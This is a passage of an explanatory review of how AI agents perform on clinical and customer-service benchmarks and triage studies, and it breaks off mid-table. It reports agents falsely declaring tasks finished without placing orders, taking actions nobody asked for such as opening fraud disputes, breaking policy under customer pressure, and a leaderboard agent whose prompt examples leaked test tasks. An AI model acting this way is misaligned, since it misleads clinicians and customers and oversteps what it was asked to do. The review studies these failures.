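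Consistency isn't much use without accuracy. On a Princeton leaderboard, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent that got 32.1% of its airline tasks right scored 0.69 for the consistency of its results because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. An agent that got 80.8% right scored slightly lower, at 0.65.

### Tasks in a health record

*MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 clinician-written tasks in ten categories and a simulated record system with 100 patients and over 700,000 entries. The agent has eight rounds to read records or send orders using FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data. Half of the categories involve only reading, and the rest can involve writing to the record system.

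The best reported result is 91%, which a second version of the benchmark's agent reached with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, *Same Patient, Different Order*, 2026). That version added a new prompt, worked examples, a memory, and tools that write web requests for the model. A fairly old model can therefore do well on short tasks if developers give it better tools. *Medmarks* (2026) notes that the second version also added 300 multi-step tasks.

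But the benchmark never carries out the orders. Its software checks only that an order is readable as data, replies that it succeeded, and grades the text of the request. The benchmark's developers explain that the record system takes about 90 seconds to start, so resetting it after every write would be slow. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses on the real record server. One address created the referral and the other rejected it. The benchmark would have returned a success message both times.

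They also ran 50 of the tasks that can involve a write five times each, with identical inputs, using two small models and two settings for how much randomness the model uses. With the larger model (Llama-3.1-8B) at the more random setting, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run:

| What differed across five identical runs | Tasks, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Anything in the orders | 43 |
| Some runs placed an order and some didn't | 26 |
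| The code, recorded value, medicine or dose | 28 |
| The orders differed but the score stayed the same | 22 |

In some of these tasks, placing no order can be the right decision, so a run without an order may have been correct. The models were weak, succeeding on 18% to 31% of runs. In nearly all the cases where the score hid a difference, the agent had failed every time, but in different ways. No task had five successful runs with clinically different orders. The study is good evidence that a single score can miss large changes in what an agent does, but its percentages probably don't apply to the best current models.

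A hospital may not be able to fix this by turning off the randomness. When the researchers did so on a server also handling other requests, 4 of 12 tests still produced more than one version of the text. The researchers didn't check whether the orders changed.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in which the record system does carry out the orders. Its 100 tasks are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. They cover 21 specialties and need 27 tool calls on average. An agent might have to review a patient's history, choose a treatment, order it and write a plan. Software then checks whether the right orders exist, and a language model helps grade the reasoning and the notes. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of that task's checkpoints.

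| Model | One run | All three runs | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |

Under the simple formula, an agent would need a success rate of about 97% per step to complete 46% of 27-step tasks, so a low score on whole tasks doesn't mean that the agent gets most steps wrong. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance on every task, it would complete only about 10% of them three times in a row. It actually completed 28%, so it can do some tasks fairly reliably. But about 40% of its successful runs were on tasks that it failed in another run, and a doctor who saw only one of those successes would get a false impression of its reliability. The results date from May, and newer models would probably do better.

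Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, the largest group, while problems with finding data accounted for 10%. In the reasoning failures, the agent usually reached the right general conclusion but left out something like a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Another 19.4% of failures concerned actions, most often because the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never placed it. In Ms A's case, the note would list a blood test on Friday, but nobody would be expecting her because the test had not been ordered.

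### Customer service under a written policy

The τ-bench tests are closer to Mr B's situation. A language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent must handle it by talking to the customer and using tools while following a written company policy. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. A newer version also requires that the customer receive the necessary information in airline and retail tasks, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). An agent can still skip a check and pass if the database ends up right. For example, an agent that never confirmed Mr B's identity would pass as long as the caller really was Mr B.

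*MUA-RL* (2025) lists 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, and 114 telecom tasks in the second version, τ²-bench. In the telecom tasks the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide them through changing settings on their phone. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the original tasks, and its pass^8 in retail (the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts) was below 25%. Scores are now much higher, and the best model got 80.0% in *τ²-Bench Airline*, a set of runs by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models.

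Sierra, the customer-service agent company behind these tests, has since made a harder one called *τ-knowledge*. It is set in a fictional bank with 698 documents, including product terms and internal procedures. Each task needs information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls on average. GPT-5.2, the best model at the test's launch in March, completed 25.5% of tasks in one run and 9.3% in all four runs. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

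Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' independent runs, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Even the best agent therefore still fails about half of the tasks. Part of the rise in scores may come from differences in the set-up, but the rise is large enough that the models have probably improved.

Finding the right documents is only part of the task. When Sierra gave agents the right documents at launch, the best score was still only about 40%. Agents also have to apply the rules in the right order and notice when a customer says something that changes which rules apply. Sierra found that weak agents search once at the start, while strong ones search again when the conversation changes direction. If Mr B mentions his oxygen concentrator halfway through a call about his bill, a weak agent may carry on with the ordinary debt procedure.

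### Chains of calls in business software

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM, tests how well agents combine many pieces of business software. It has over 8,000 software functions in 62 subject areas, from finance to films. Software reruns all of the agent's calls and checks whether the results contain the necessary facts, so an agent can pass with an unusual sequence of calls. A language model then judges the final answer. If a question restricts which sources the agent may use, software also checks that the agent complied.

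| Type of question | Calls needed, on average | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One ready-made function | 1.0 | 70.4% |
| Several general functions combined | about 4 | 50–51% |
| A chain of ready-made functions | 2.0 | 52.4% |
| Functions and documents, some with rules | 1.3 | 26.0% |

Even on questions that needed only one call, GPT-5.5 failed 30% of the time. It chose the right function 93% of the time, but got both the function and the inputs right only 82% of the time. In 11% of cases it made the right call but gave a wrong answer, more often because it added unsupported information than because it misread the result. If two independent steps each succeeded 70.4% of the time, both would succeed about 50% of the time. That is close to the 52.4% success rate for chains, though the chains were tested on different questions.

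More worryingly, the models rarely declined when the rules about sources made a question impossible to answer. GPT-5.5 correctly declined 4.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 2.4%, and the best model 17.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only about 82 questions, so the ranking means little. The rules were rather artificial (one banned the use of documents for questions about films), but Mr B's supplier might forbid its agent to use medical details for marketing, and would then need the agent to stop when it can't answer without them.

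CRMArena-Pro, another test based on business records, covers a different kind of restraint. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents to company procedures, describes it as a test of confidentiality. If a caller says he is Mr B's brother and asks what equipment Mr B has at home, the agent should refuse, even though any agent could easily answer.

### The errors that recur

Most failures in these tests are clerical errors that human staff also make, though an agent can repeat them much faster.

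| Error | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The agent reads the blood results of another patient and applies them to Ms A | In VAKRA, GPT-5.5 carried the right value from one call to the next in about 60% of the chained questions examined |
| Wrong parameter | It sets Mr B's instalments at £400 instead of £40 | In VAKRA, GPT-5.5 chose the right function but gave a wrong input in 11% of one-call questions |
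| Skipped step | It notes that Ms A needs a blood test and doesn't order it | This was the commonest action failure in PhysicianBench |
| Broken policy | It cancels a fee because Mr B keeps insisting | Airline agents had compliance scores from 0.78 to 0.99 |
| False report of completion | It tells the nurse that a referral has gone through when the server rejected it | In the MedAgentBench reruns, agents often declared themselves finished without placing the order |
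| Failure to ask | It assumes that Ms A's missing weight readings were normal | An agent that calculated risks from emergency notes did this |

The compliance scores come from *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, another page of the Princeton leaderboard. They cover all policy breaches, so they don't show how often agents give in to customer pressure. The banking tasks can include such pressure, for example a customer's claim that contradicts the policy, but a single success rate doesn't separate those failures from the rest.

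Software is sometimes partly to blame for false reports. In the reruns by Bellibatlu and colleagues, an agent that sent a referral to the wrong address received a success message, so it had no reason to try again. Missing orders are harder to blame on the software. In the 26 tasks where the larger model placed an order on some runs and not others, 72 runs produced no order. The agent declared that it was finished in 61 of those and ran out of turns in only four. It may have been right to order nothing in some of the 61, but a nurse reading "finished" couldn't tell which.

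The evidence on failing to ask for missing information comes from an older system, *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-4 a library of medical risk calculators. The agent answered 87.7% of 350 multiple-choice questions correctly. It then ran on 698 real emergency department notes, and physicians reviewed 80 of its calculations. Where the calculator suited the patient at least partly, they judged 52.3% of the calculations correct and another 28.5% partly correct. Wrong assumptions about missing values caused the two worst results, which were for a heart risk score and a rule about neck injuries. The physicians reviewed only the patients the agent had ranked as most at risk, so the study can't show how many high-risk patients it missed.

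Agents also make the opposite mistake of doing too much. Sierra found that many models complete the task correctly and then do something the customer didn't ask for, such as opening a fraud dispute alongside a replacement card. If Ms A's agent booked her a call and also cancelled next week's appointment because it seemed unnecessary, a test that checked only for the call would count that as a success. The τ-bench method would catch the cancellation because it compares the whole database.

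### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark tasks can themselves be faulty. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have problems such as incorrect answers, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions, so an agent that did everything right could score as low as 52%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54.0% on the original tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), but it is unclear how much of the shortfall was the agent's fault. The best agent on Princeton's cleaned set scored 83.1%.

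Sierra has responded by adding users' corrections to the latest version of the benchmark, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks. But *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation published this month, reports that the benchmark still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single right answer. VAKRA has some of these problems too. Naik and colleagues had people check 60 of its chained questions, and the reviewers rated 87% as high quality.

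Scores can also be too high. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in its instructions included tasks from the test.

The customers in these tests are language models following a script, and they may be clearer and more patient than someone frightened of losing his electricity. *CAST* (2026) describes an extension called τ-trait that varies the customer's personality and adds 20 telehealth tasks. This is a useful start, but a language model still plays the customer. PhysicianBench has no simulated patient, so it can't show whether an agent would ask Ms A about the ibuprofen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and list work with simulated patients and doctors as a next step.

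Benchmark data are also usually cleaner than a real organisation's. PhysicianBench is more realistic than most, because its records come from real patients and keep many of their irregularities. But its reviewers checked that each task was clear and matched the record. Nobody checks Ms A's message in this way before she sends it, and her medicine list may be wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how many runs are enough. The MedAgentBench developers defend scoring a single attempt by arguing that one wrong action can have serious consequences. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this is a reason to repeat each task, since a single attempt can't show whether the wrong action will recur. They are right, and a hospital choosing an agent can run each task a few more times even if a public leaderboard can't.

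The main scores don't measure how much harm a failure would do. Two agents that each complete 90 of 100 tasks get the same score, even if one fails the other ten by forgetting to file a note and the second fails them by doubling the dose of warfarin. A clinic could have a doctor rate the harm in each failed run, using the same kind of ratio that it used to decide when a call to Ms A is worthwhile. If a doubled dose counts as 50 times as bad as a missing note, the second agent's failures would have a total harm rating 50 times as high as the first's.

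## How well do tool-using agents triage patients?

An agent that completes its tasks can still misjudge how urgent a case is. Testing that judgement requires real patients and clinicians who rate the same cases. The test closest to Ms A's situation is in *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates Sentinel, an agent that triages readings from devices in patients' homes. The test used records from AnsibleHealth, the American company that built Sentinel and monitors people with long-term illnesses.

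Earlier attempts to monitor heart failure at home mostly failed. In one large trial that Kim and colleagues describe, over six months the average patient set off 35 alerts that required staff to make contact. Staff had no set procedure for responding, and readmissions and deaths didn't fall significantly. In a later trial, doctors monitored the readings day and night and deaths fell by 30%, but few health systems could afford to copy it. Sentinel is meant to do most of that monitoring with software.

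### What Sentinel caught

For each reading, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) can call 21 tools, most of which fetch patient data such as medicines, hospital stays, notes and past readings. The data come from ordinary health records, not a knowledge graph. The model decides what to look up and makes about 10 calls per reading, or 14 for those it rates as emergencies. It then picks one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue.

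The main test used 500 readings of blood pressure, oxygen level or weight from 340 patients, all taken within 24 hours. The patients' average age was 70, and about a third had heart failure. Each reading went to three clinicians from a group of three doctors and three nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced clinical training), who rated it without seeing the agent's rating. The majority rating was the reference standard. All three clinicians chose different levels for 33 readings, so these had no majority and were excluded, leaving 467.

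| Majority rating | Readings | Sentinel agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 | 23 (96%) |
| Urgent | 80 | 45 (56%) |
| Monitor | 121 | 53 (44%) |
| Not an issue | 242 | 203 (84%) |

If emergency and urgent readings count together as "actionable", Sentinel identified 92 of the 104 actionable readings (88.5% sensitivity) and correctly classified 311 of the other 363 as not actionable (85.7% specificity).

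Most of the errors behind the 56% figure for urgent readings were in the safer direction. The published totals imply that Sentinel rated 23 or 24 of the 80 urgent readings as emergencies and only 11 or 12 as less than urgent. Because of this caution, many of its emergency ratings were too high. Sentinel rated 56 readings as emergencies, and the majority of clinicians agreed on only 23 (41%). At the rates in this test, a service with 1,000 readings a day would get about 126 emergency alerts, each calling for contact within an hour, and about 206 urgent ones.

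### Would a simple rule do better?

Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel with two sets of rules that use no language model. The fixed rules flag readings beyond set limits, such as a systolic blood pressure over 180 or, in someone with heart failure, a weight gain of more than 0.9 kg in a day. The adaptive rules compare each reading with the patient's readings from the past 30 days and flag large deviations.

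| | Sentinel | Fixed rules | Adaptive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable readings caught, of 104 | 92 | 102 | 19 |
| False alarms, of 363 | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Exact level correct | 69.4% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

The adaptive rules did badly because a patient whose blood pressure is always dangerously high looks normal compared with his own usual readings. They did slightly worse on exact levels than a program that always answered "not an issue", which would have scored 51.8%.

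The fixed rules are a stronger alternative to Sentinel. They caught 10 more actionable readings but raised 96 more false alarms, so they do less harm if missing an actionable reading is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 50 times as bad, as in Ms A's example, the total harm is 248 for the fixed rules (2 misses × 50 + 148 false alarms) and 652 for Sentinel (12 × 50 + 52).

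That calculation assumes that staff can answer every alarm, which earlier monitoring programmes struggled to do. It also leaves out Sentinel's main advantage, its ability to rank readings. The fixed rules flagged all 24 emergencies, but only as urgent, the same label they gave 226 other readings. A clinic might do better with both, for example by having a person check any reading that the rules flag and Sentinel dismisses, but the study didn't test that combination.

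### Did it beat the clinicians?

Kim and colleagues claim that Sentinel was better than every individual clinician at catching both emergencies and actionable readings. For each reading, they set aside one of the three clinicians and judged both that clinician and the agent against the rating the other two shared. By this measure, Sentinel caught 39 of 40 emergencies and 140 of 154 actionable readings, while the clinicians' combined totals were 24 and 107.

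One nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 actionable readings, while Sentinel caught 19 of the same 21, which contradicts half of the claim. But the nurse practitioner rated only one of eight emergencies as an emergency and nearly all the rest as urgent, so those patients could have waited a day instead of an hour.

The 40 emergencies also include some readings more than once. A reading on which all three clinicians agreed is counted three times, once for each clinician removed, while a reading with one dissenter is counted once. The totals fit only if eight emergencies were unanimous and 16 had a dissenter (3 × 8 + 16 = 40). So the 39 out of 40 is the earlier 23 out of 24 with the unanimous readings counted three times. With 24 emergencies, the 95% interval for Sentinel's sensitivity runs from about 80% to 99%, and at the lower end it would miss one emergency in five.

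When the remaining two clinicians disagreed, the researchers dropped the reading from that comparison. This removed between 36% and 46% of each clinician's readings, probably including many of the hardest. The method treats the agent and the clinician equally, but it can't show which does better on cases where experts disagree.

The clinicians may also have underperformed. They had unlimited time, yet their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds, compared with 94.5 seconds for Sentinel. They worked from a prepared summary, while the agent searched the record itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the gap, and argue that Sentinel's strength lies in checking the context every time. This claim about diligence is plausible, since a busy nurse may skim too, but a study of nurses doing their normal work would test it better.

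All the authors, including the six clinicians, list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. The clinicians rated the readings without seeing Sentinel's answers, which limits how much this affiliation could have biased the reference standard.

The check on overtriage was less well protected against bias, because the doctors could see the agent's full reasoning and may have been persuaded by it. Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority did, 17 of them by at least two levels, and two doctors reviewed those 17. The paper reports that one doctor supported the agent in 88% of the cases and the other in 94%, and that both did in all 17 after discussion. These percentages include "debatable" cases, where the doctor thought the majority's rating was too low but the agent's was too high. The doctors chose the agent's level or a higher one in 7 and 11 of the 17 cases, respectively.

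Some of these cases are still impressive. In one, an 87-year-old woman who had left hospital a day earlier weighed 72.05 kg, and most of the clinicians rated this "not an issue". Sentinel found that her usual weight was below 69 kg and that her oxygen level had dropped, and rated the reading urgent. One reviewing doctor agreed and the other called it an emergency. Her situation is very close to Ms A's, except that Ms A has no earlier weights on record.

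To measure consistency, the researchers ran the agent five times on each of 100 readings, and it gave the same level all five times for 83 of them. Three of the six clinicians were more consistent, at 85%, 90% and 95%, although the researchers write that the agent beat most of them. More than half of the agent's ratings in this test were "not an issue", the level at which it was most consistent. It was least consistent at "urgent".

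Kim and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one model on one organisation's patients, and didn't examine the follow-up actions the agent recommends or whether it does worse for some groups. Most importantly, the study was retrospective and didn't affect anyone's care, so it can't show whether Sentinel keeps people out of hospital. The researchers plan a prospective study. For now, their results are good evidence for running Sentinel alongside nurses, but weak evidence for letting it dismiss readings on its own.

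### When the evidence arrives in pieces

Unlike Sentinel, which starts from a reading and a record it can search, a triage nurse in an emergency department starts from whatever the patient says first and learns the rest in conversation. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models without tools can triage this way.

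The researchers took 425 emergency visits from a public database in which nurses had rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each model rated the patient first from the complete written record, then at five points in a simulated conversation between nurse and patient. The first of these points came after four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming).

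They measured agreement with the nurses' ratings by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the number of patients whom the model rated i and the nurse rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the distance between ratings, an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

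| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of the models improved significantly as the conversation went on, and both Qwen models got significantly worse. Telling the models to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote of five answers, mostly lowered the scores. Every model also rated patients at level 1, the most urgent level, as less urgent than they were.

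When asked, Claude and GPT found warning signs in the later turns, and more of them in sicker patients. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct triage level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its earlier value as more turns arrived.

In a further test on 50 of the conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. Most models committed by the halfway point, while three clinicians tended to wait longer. The clinicians' kappas ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, and the best model's was 0.30.

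Srirag and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the chief complaint. Deleting the opening turns lowered early scores, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. But when the models had the rest of the conversation, deleting the opening lowered kappa by only 0.01 to 0.09, and for three of the six models the drop could have been chance. So the evidence that models fail to use later information is stronger than the evidence that the first complaint determines their answer.

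The simulated conversations may also exaggerate the problem. On 50 conversations written by clinicians, the models' final kappas were higher, between 0.48 and 0.63, though again they didn't improve significantly after the first four turns. The clinicians' near-perfect scores are higher than nurses usually reach with real patients, perhaps because software wrote the simulated conversations from cases with a known rating.

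If Ms A begins with her sore knee and only later mentions her weight and the ibuprofen, a model that settles on "knee pain" will send her to the routine queue. Sentinel used the same Claude model as the conversation study but never had to interview anyone, so its results don't show that the model would avoid this failure.

### Real emergency visits, with and without tools

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of plain models here, compared the models' Emergency Severity Index (ESI) ratings with specialised nurses' ratings for 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that structured the decision step by step reached the top of that range. The choice of prompt seemed to affect agreement more than the choice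 of model.

Most of the models were overconfident. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points. With a gap of 36 points, a model could report 90% confidence and be right 54% of the time. Repeating the test produced substantially different outputs in 23% of cases.

*TriAgent* (Ibrahim, AlSanousi and Serag, 2026), in contrast, uses tools and is designed for emergencies in which a patient's history is unavailable. A small model, GPT-5-nano, coordinates modules that assess urgency, find similar past cases, draft a plan and check for drug interactions and allergies. It makes a median of seven tool calls per case.

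TriAgent was tested on 1,000 real visits, split almost equally between critical (ESI 1), urgent (ESI 2) and routine patients. A language model had rewritten each hospital discharge note as a fragmentary account in the patient's voice. TriAgent identified 85.0% of critical patients and assigned the right triage level to 65.7% of all patients. The same model without the agent's modules identified 14.7% of critical patients and assigned the right level to 43.4% of all patients.

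Most of this gap could come from the conventional classifier that produces TriAgent's urgency rating. It was trained on 415,423 earlier visits, and the plain model had no such training. Ibrahim and colleagues credit the gap to TriAgent's architecture and stress that both systems received the same vital signs. The paper doesn't test the classifier on its own, which would show how much of the gap it explains.

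In a small review, an earlier version that relied more on the language model's judgement identified only three of seven critical patients. The reviewing doctor found that it anchored on the presenting complaint, so tools alone don't seem to prevent this.

The agent also didn't always act on its ratings. It correctly rated about 284 patients as critical but sent only 216 patients of any kind through its emergency route. At least 118 of the 334 critical patients therefore went through the ordinary route. The delay was short, since the median case took about three minutes on the ordinary route and one minute on the emergency route.

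A third of the patients in this test were critical, and TriAgent wrongly rated about 17% of the non-critical patients as critical. If only 5% of patients were critical, as in Sentinel's data, about one in five of TriAgent's critical ratings would be correct.

TriAgent also gave the same level in all three runs for only half of the cases, although its decision about the emergency route was the same in 93%. Replacing GPT-5-nano with Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the level in just 8% of cases, which is surprisingly few given how much the level varied between runs of the same model.

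### What counts as the right answer?

The clinicians whose judgement serves as the reference standard often disagree. Sentinel's three reviewers were unanimous on only 43% of readings, and any two of them agreed about 60% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies in which agreement between nurses using the ESI had an average kappa of 0.79, ranging from 0.46 to 0.98.

When reviewers' labels are the reference standard, their errors can lower the score of an agent that triages every patient correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are truly urgent, and the reviewers miss 10 of them and wrongly label 10 others urgent. An agent that identified exactly the right 50 would match only 40 of the reviewers' 50 urgent labels, so its measured sensitivity would be 80%, while an agent that copied all of the reviewers' mistakes would score 100%.

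The choice of reference ratings can even reverse a comparison between models. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models without tools. On Korean records that three experts had later re-rated, o3-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o, with kappas of 0.65 and 0.60. On American records with the nurses' original ratings, it did much worse, at 0.37 against 0.56. The two sets of records differ in other ways, so the ratings may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a hospital could choose a different model depending on whose ratings it trusted.

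| System | Tools? | Reference standard | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | yes | majority of three clinicians | 0.78 |
| TriAgent | yes | one nurse's rating | 0.49 |
| Six models, complete records | no | one nurse's rating | 0.59–0.70 |
| Six models, simulated conversations | no | one nurse's rating | 0.31–0.50 |
| Sixteen models, German visits | no | one nurse's rating | 0.18–0.75 |

The studies in this table use different patients, information and scales, so their results can't be reliably ranked. They also don't prove that tools help, because none compares the same model with and without tools while holding everything else constant. TriAgent comes closest, but its classifier confounds the comparison.

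Kim and colleagues argue that Sentinel's overtriage is less serious than it looks, because the clinicians' majority rating is an unreliable standard and the agent may have flagged real problems that the majority missed. The 17 cases they reviewed give this some support. But an unreliable standard can also hide undertriage, because nobody reviewed the readings that both the agent and the majority dismissed. When the researchers instead used the highest rating from any of the three clinicians, Sentinel's sensitivity for actionable readings fell from 88.5% to 80.0%. By that standard, it missed a fifth of the readings it should have flagged.

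Checking triage decisions against what later happens to patients would help, but outcomes are also an imperfect standard. If a nurse calls Ms A early and prevents a readmission, her records will look like those of a patient who was never in danger.

### Who is misjudged?

An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Researchers often look for these errors by changing only a patient's sex or race in the record and checking whether the rating changes. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and gave them to seven models without tools.

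The largest gaps were close to a full triage level. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and White men 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. No model rated White men as the most urgent group. This is roughly the reverse of the bias in human triage, where nurses' ratings disadvantage Black and Hispanic patients, according to research cited by Srirag and colleagues. Lee and colleagues suggest that the companies' later training of the models may have overcorrected, but they didn't test this.

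Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between those two groups fell from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level, and o3-mini, which reasons by default, showed no significant bias. Significant racial differences still remained in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now old.

In a later study, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social details. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Overtriage doesn't necessarily benefit a group, since a higher urgency rating may lead to an unnecessary procedure.

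*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models by swapping patients' gender and found that a model can look fair overall while treating subgroups differently. GPT-4.1-Nano treated men and women almost equally on average, but among Asian patients it underrated women 77% as often as men. Bias against women was concentrated in older patients, which doesn't match the pattern in human emergency care. The study measured changes in the models' ratings, not harm to patients.

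Agents that learn from past triage can also inherit its biases. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses this to look for bias in human triage decisions, by training a model to imitate them and then swapping patients' sex. TriAgent's classifier also learned from nurses' past ratings, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't report its accuracy by sex or race.

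### When the record is thin

Swapping a label leaves the rest of the record unchanged, so it can't detect inequality caused by differences in how much is recorded. People who have trouble getting care have fewer visits, diagnoses and readings on record, so an agent has less information about them. None of these studies measured how triage accuracy depends on the length of a patient's record, but their designs show how a short record could lead to undertriage.

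Sentinel recognised the danger to the 87-year-old woman because it had her usual weight for comparison. Ms A has only one weight on record, so her reading of 72 kg means very little. The adaptive rules in the same study rated any reading with fewer than 10 earlier ones as "not an issue", so a lack of data produced false reassurance. Sentinel was instructed not to escalate solely because a patient had had no recent contact with clinicians. This sensibly reduces needless alerts, but for someone who can't get an appointment, the lack of contact may be part of the danger.

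Missing data can raise a rating as well as lower it. In emergency departments, the sickest patients often go straight to treatment before anyone records their vital signs, so TriAgent's classifier treats missing measurements as a sign of possible danger. An agent that applied this rule to home monitoring, or a home-monitoring rule to an emergency department, could easily be wrong.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found language models more robust than conventional machine learning to missing data and to changes in the patient population. The models may still perform worse for patients with sparse records than for those with full ones.

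Sentinel's results can't settle this, because its patients had a median of 19 recorded conditions and were already enrolled in a monitoring programme.

A clinic can report sensitivity separately for patients with few earlier readings to see how well the agent detects problems in them. It can also stop the agent from choosing "not an issue" when there is no earlier reading for comparison. For Ms A, the agent could ask the hospital what she weighed when she left yesterday.

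## Is triage safer when the agent follows a written guideline?

Nurses who triage by telephone usually work from a written guideline. They pick the one that fits the caller's complaint and go through its questions, starting with signs of an emergency. An agent can do the same if the model picks a guideline and answers its questions from the patient's words, and fixed rules turn the answers into a level of urgency. In Sentinel, the model instead decides what to look up and then judges the urgency itself.

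A model's own judgement can fail badly. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's consumer health tool gave 960 responses to cases written by clinicians and undertriaged 52% of the emergencies.

### From guideline to decision graph

A decision graph stores a guideline as a set of questions, with each answer leading to another question or to a result. The short example below, for weight gain in heart failure, is invented and isn't medical advice.

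| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is she short of breath at rest? | Call an ambulance | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Has she gained more than 1 kg in a day or 2 kg in a week? | Go to question 3 | Go to question 4 |
| 3. Is she more breathless than usual when she walks? | See a clinician within four hours | Nurse calls today |
| 4. Has she taken an anti-inflammatory painkiller? | Nurse calls today | Weigh again tomorrow |

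Suppose the hospital reports that Ms A weighed 70.9 kg when she left yesterday. She weighs 72.4 kg today, so she has gained 1.5 kg. She says she is breathing normally in her chair and on the stairs. Her answers are therefore no, yes and no, and the result is a call from a nurse today. The same answers always give the same result, and the nurse can see which of them led to the call.

The example also has two weaknesses that real guidelines can share. First, question 2 would have no answer without the hospital's figure, and software that treated "unknown" as "no" could tell her to weigh herself again tomorrow. Second, she never reaches question 4 because she gained weight, so the agent doesn't ask about the ibuprofen.

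*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces executable guidelines back to systems from the 1990s, which needed structured data. A language model can now take ordinary speech or notes and extract the data a guideline needs.

A guideline also leads the agent to ask about facts that patients may not think to mention. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes research in which people often gave a chatbot too little information for a diagnosis, and small changes in their wording often changed the advice dramatically.

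### Following the nurses' own guidelines

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two designs. Its system uses 314 adult guidelines that nurses already use on the telephone. It starts from the note a nurse writes during the call. A search narrows the guidelines to 50, and the model picks one and marks every question in it true or false.

These guidelines are ordered lists, with the questions grouped by urgency from "call an ambulance now" down to "home care". If level 1 is the most urgent, the rule is

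result = the smallest j for which some answer at level j is true

Under the rule, if the model overlooks a symptom, that can only lower the urgency of the result or leave it unchanged, and if it invents one, that can only raise the urgency or leave it unchanged. The exceptions are a few questions that send the patient to a different guideline, where the process starts again.

Janiszewski and colleagues tested four methods on 566 invented cases, all with GPT-5.2 set to a low level of reasoning. The percentages are rounded.

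| Method | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
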